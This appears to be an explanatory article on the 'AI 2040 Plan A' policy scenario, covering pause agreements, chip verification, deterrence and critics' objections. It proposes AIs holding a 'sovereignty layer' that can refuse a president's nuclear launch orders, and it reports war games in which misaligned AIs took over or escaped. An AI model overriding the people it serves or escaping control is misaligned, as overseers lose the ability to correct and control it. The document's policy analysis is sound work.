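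Governments would also have to prepare for the handover in 2040. Alexander divides government into a "policy layer", which people would keep, and a "sovereignty layer", which AIs would take over. A president would still make the day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This is meant to prevent the disasters that humans could still cause while waiting for superintelligence.

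This is a lot of power to give away by a particular year. A review called *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the authors seem careful not to say the handover would be wise. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise its drafts, would want a far slower handover. In the scenario, people only begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and Ngo doubts that most people could understand and agree to such a change within a year.

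### Why not wait longer?

The authors' main reason for not planning a fifty-year delay is that agreements break down, although Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough. Alexander gives the example of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades until the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He writes that the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years".

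Suppose, for illustration, that a deal to pause AI had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting twenty and only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Any constant yearly risk of collapse makes a very long pause unlikely to last.

A late collapse would also be more dangerous than an early one because the intelligence explosion would be faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates how much faster. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times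 as fast and take less than a day, which is too little time for any institution to respond.

The proposed response to a country that cheats on an AI deal is to destroy its new data centres, but Davidson doubts that anyone would do it. A country that launches nuclear missiles can expect missiles in return, whereas one that cheats on an AI deal might reasonably hope to get away with it, because its rival would have to wreck its own economy to punish it. Kokotajlo replies that this deterrent is deliberate, since it would stop governments from destroying data centres over a trade dispute, but he admits that it might also stop them when they should act. For example, if a new president claimed fairly convincingly that American companies had found a safe way to build superintelligence, other countries might be "too chicken" to do anything except hope.

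Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If that deal broke down, companies would first have to build more data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, because new kinds of AI are more likely than extra copies of old ones to break existing safety methods, and because plentiful chips would make safe but inefficient designs practical. The choice depends on whether a government would really destroy the data centres, because Davidson's plan is much safer if it wouldn't.

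Hidden chips also limit how long governments can wait. According to Alexander, the project thinks inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that mattered militarily. This is roughly consistent with the rule that a tenfold change in computing power changes the speed of progress fivefold. By that rule, the secret program would move about seven times more slowly than a company that owned a quarter of the world's chips, so an explosion that took the company one year would take the program about seven. It could take less if the program copied published research, so a ten-year delay may already be near the limit.

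Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a small secret project could move much faster. If a few chips were enough, today's largest companies, which have vastly more, could reach superintelligence within months, and stopping them would be even more urgent.

Finally, better algorithms and cheaper chips could one day let a university train a dangerous AI. An agreement to monitor large data centres would then be useless. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress somewhat with few downsides, but that stopping it completely might require authoritarian measures. He also thinks other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would accumulate during the wait, but those dangers alone would not stop him from accepting a delay of decades.

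### How likely is any of this?

*Plan A* estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like its plan happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

The plan could still be worthwhile despite these odds. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. If the plan reduced the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, each percentage point added to its chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by about a third of a percentage point.

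He thinks the most likely failure is that a regulator approves a dangerous AI by mistake. He would worry about this most in the early years, when regulators had little experience. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down.

The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal. These went much better on average, but some still went wrong. In one, the countries limited computing power but couldn't see what companies were doing with it, and safety research hardly advanced. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

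In the ordinary games, governments quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after an AI had escaped. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players knew they were in a game about AI disasters and one of them decided whether the AIs were aligned. Kokotajlo concludes only that frightened leaders may consider measures they would reject today. He also cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model over security fears.

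### Is the plan selectively optimistic?

Ngo's main complaint is that the scenario is an "optimistic forecast", neither a prediction nor a set of recommendations. It assumes that the American government is wise, while other countries pursue their interests as usual. Readers can't easily tell whether the authors want a given event or merely think it is the best that politics would allow. Ngo advised them to leave out all dates after the deal because nobody can know how quickly alignment research will go, but they put 2040 in the title.

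Kokotajlo admits that the group could have been clearer, and says readers should treat the main recommendations as recommendations and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would follow. For example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans in the scenario because he thinks this would probably happen, though he would like the payments to be equal in the long run. Alexander adds that the group will recommend a slower pace if one is needed in the 2030s. This flexibility makes the plan more sensible, but it also means that nobody should treat 2040 as a target.

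Other critics think the plan neglects domestic politics. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects, so they might not think of a deal on AI as a way to handle China. He also wondered why the government in the scenario doesn't simply take over the AI companies. The government has legal powers it might use, and a candidate who promised to take over unpopular companies might well beat one who promised a complicated treaty.

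Ngo thinks the US and Chinese governments will fear what AI does at home more than they fear each other. In the United States, each party fears the other will control AI, and the Chinese leadership cares a great deal about stability. Both countries might therefore slow down without a treaty. He argues that the scenario could help cause a race by treating one as the natural state of affairs.

Kokotajlo has largely accepted this criticism. He now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi listed ten leading objections and found that a large share of his readers' responses were about something else, so there will probably be more revisions.

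### Other ways to gain time

*Plan S*, the project's name for a shutdown, would let people keep using existing AIs but forbid new ones. Kokotajlo expects that even then, existing AIs would bring changes as large as the internet's over twenty years, because businesses have hardly begun to use them. He prefers *Plan A* because he thinks a shutdown would eventually fail and leave the world back in a race, perhaps with a secret project ahead of everyone. He might switch to *Plan S* if he became convinced that countries could keep an agreement for decades.

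*Plan S* allows chip factories to grow slowly. A reader on the Alignment Forum suggested that governments could instead reduce the number of chips and ban research on more efficient ones. If somebody then left the agreement, the race would restart with less computing power than before, which would make a failed shutdown less dangerous.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for decades, has drafted a treaty along similar lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than *Plan A*'s limit on ability, because inspectors wouldn't have to judge how capable a model was.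 But someone would have to decide which research to ban, and some of that research takes very few chips.

Deterrence could delay superintelligence without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments would sabotage a rival that seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, and that the threat should discourage anyone from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". But a government might not notice a rival's breakthrough in time, or might attack because of a false alarm. An attack on a data centre near Washington or Beijing could also start a war. *AI 2040 Plan A* would put data centres in third countries to try to reduce that danger.

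The United States could also begin alone. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and training. They now use perhaps half for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by a quarter to a half. Customers might benefit from lower prices. He doesn't think China would gain much, because Chinese companies copy so many American ideas that they would slow down too.

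Lowering the share of a company's computing power used for research from 50% to 20% would cut its research computing by 60%. If its total computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, its research computing would return to its original level in about nine months. So the rule would mostly delay progress once, by less than a year, unless the government kept lowering the share.

Amodei asks for a similar amount of time when he calls to "pace the frontier." The waits in his proposed law might add a year or a little more to a takeoff. If Kokotajlo is right about how hard alignment is, nobody could solve it in that time, but diplomats could finish a treaty.

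### What delay would cost

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die during a delay who might otherwise have lived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the timing from the point of view of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas Kokotajlo compares even *Plan A* to playing Russian roulette with everyone. On many assumptions, Bostrom finds that people should accept a substantial risk of catastrophe, move quickly until AI is very capable, and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

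A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how likely people think human extinction is. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would span about 600 million deaths, or 7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths from its first day, the delay would save lives only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than seven percentage points. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fear of a race would easily accept a delay on those terms, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would refuse, since even perfect safety would lower the risk by only five points.

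The real threshold is probably lower than seven points, because superintelligence couldn't prevent every death at once and *Plan A* doesn't postpone all the benefits. Alexander hopes that expert-level AI will have cured cancer by 2035. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born would accept a longer delay to avoid extinction. A complete shutdown would delay more of the benefits, because it would postpone expert-level AI as well.

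Delay could also give governments too much power. Under *Plan A*, officials decide which algorithms are safe and how companies may use their chips, and a president who wanted to be a dictator might abuse that power. Kokotajlo strongly rejects this criticism because he thinks the easiest way to become a dictator is to get superintelligence before anyone else, which the plan forbids, and that open research would make it hard to give AIs secret instructions. But a president could still favour friendly companies or ignore the limits, and one of the group's own war games ended in dictatorship. Kokotajlo suggests having a congressional committee or the Supreme Court oversee the president's decisions on American regulation.

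Rivals may not want a deal, or may not comply with one. Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that their position will improve with time. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they saw that they couldn't catch up. Smuggling could spoil a deal even if both sides wanted it. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the chips in China are, it can't prove to the Americans that it isn't hiding any. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the US export controls properly or drop them.

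How much the plan would delay AI's benefits also depends on whether forecasts of fast AI progress are right. If AI would not have matched top experts until 2045, a ban on exceeding that level in 2035 would hardly delay those benefits. The inspections would still cost money, but not much. The project expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later monitoring to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

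### Could a deal be ready by 2029?

*Plan A* is supposed to give governments time to build institutions, but it needs some institutions before it can begin. Somebody has to know where the chips are, check what they are being used for, and have the legal power to stop a company.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could start some of the checking at once if governments let them into data centres. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left the building. But cameras can't show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model, so inspectors would also need special monitoring equipment.

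Alexander said in July 2026 that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to groups that are developing it, so he knows the field but may be inclined to optimism. The work is still at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, offers a first general design for readers to criticise before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such systems and so has an interest in their success, describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Even if the pilot works, manufacturers would have to produce the equipment for every large data centre in two countries that don't trust each other.

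A president who takes office in January 2029 would have at most two years to negotiate the deal in *Plan A* and get its checks running in 2030. The Montreal Protocol took two and a half years to reach its first limits and, unlike this deal, didn't require Americans to inspect Chinese factories. The deal would have to be quicker than any comparable agreement, so most of the preparation would have to happen in 2027 and 2028.

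The two countries could start with a crude deal. The six-month halt in 2029 is meant to give them time to set up something better, and a complete stop is easier to check than a limit on certain kinds of training. Each government can also do much of the preparation without the other's consent, by registering its own chips, training inspectors and passing a law that lets it halt a training run. These steps would be useful even if the other country refused a deal, though in the United States the law would need a president willing to sign it.

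A worse problem is that a deal in 2029 could come too late. Kokotajlo's July forecast gives an even chance that AI will be doing all the research before the next president is inaugurated. The project's November update moved the likely date to 2027, so superintelligence would arrive before the deal if it followed within a year or so. Kokotajlo gives this uncertainty as a reason to start with American regulation, since a breakthrough could happen while diplomats were still negotiating.

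If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, *Plan A*'s timetable can still work, but only if engineers start on the monitoring equipment early. If they start in early 2027, they could have it ready by the time the president takes office, even if they need the full two years. If they wait for the president to ask for it, they could still be working on it at the end of 2030.
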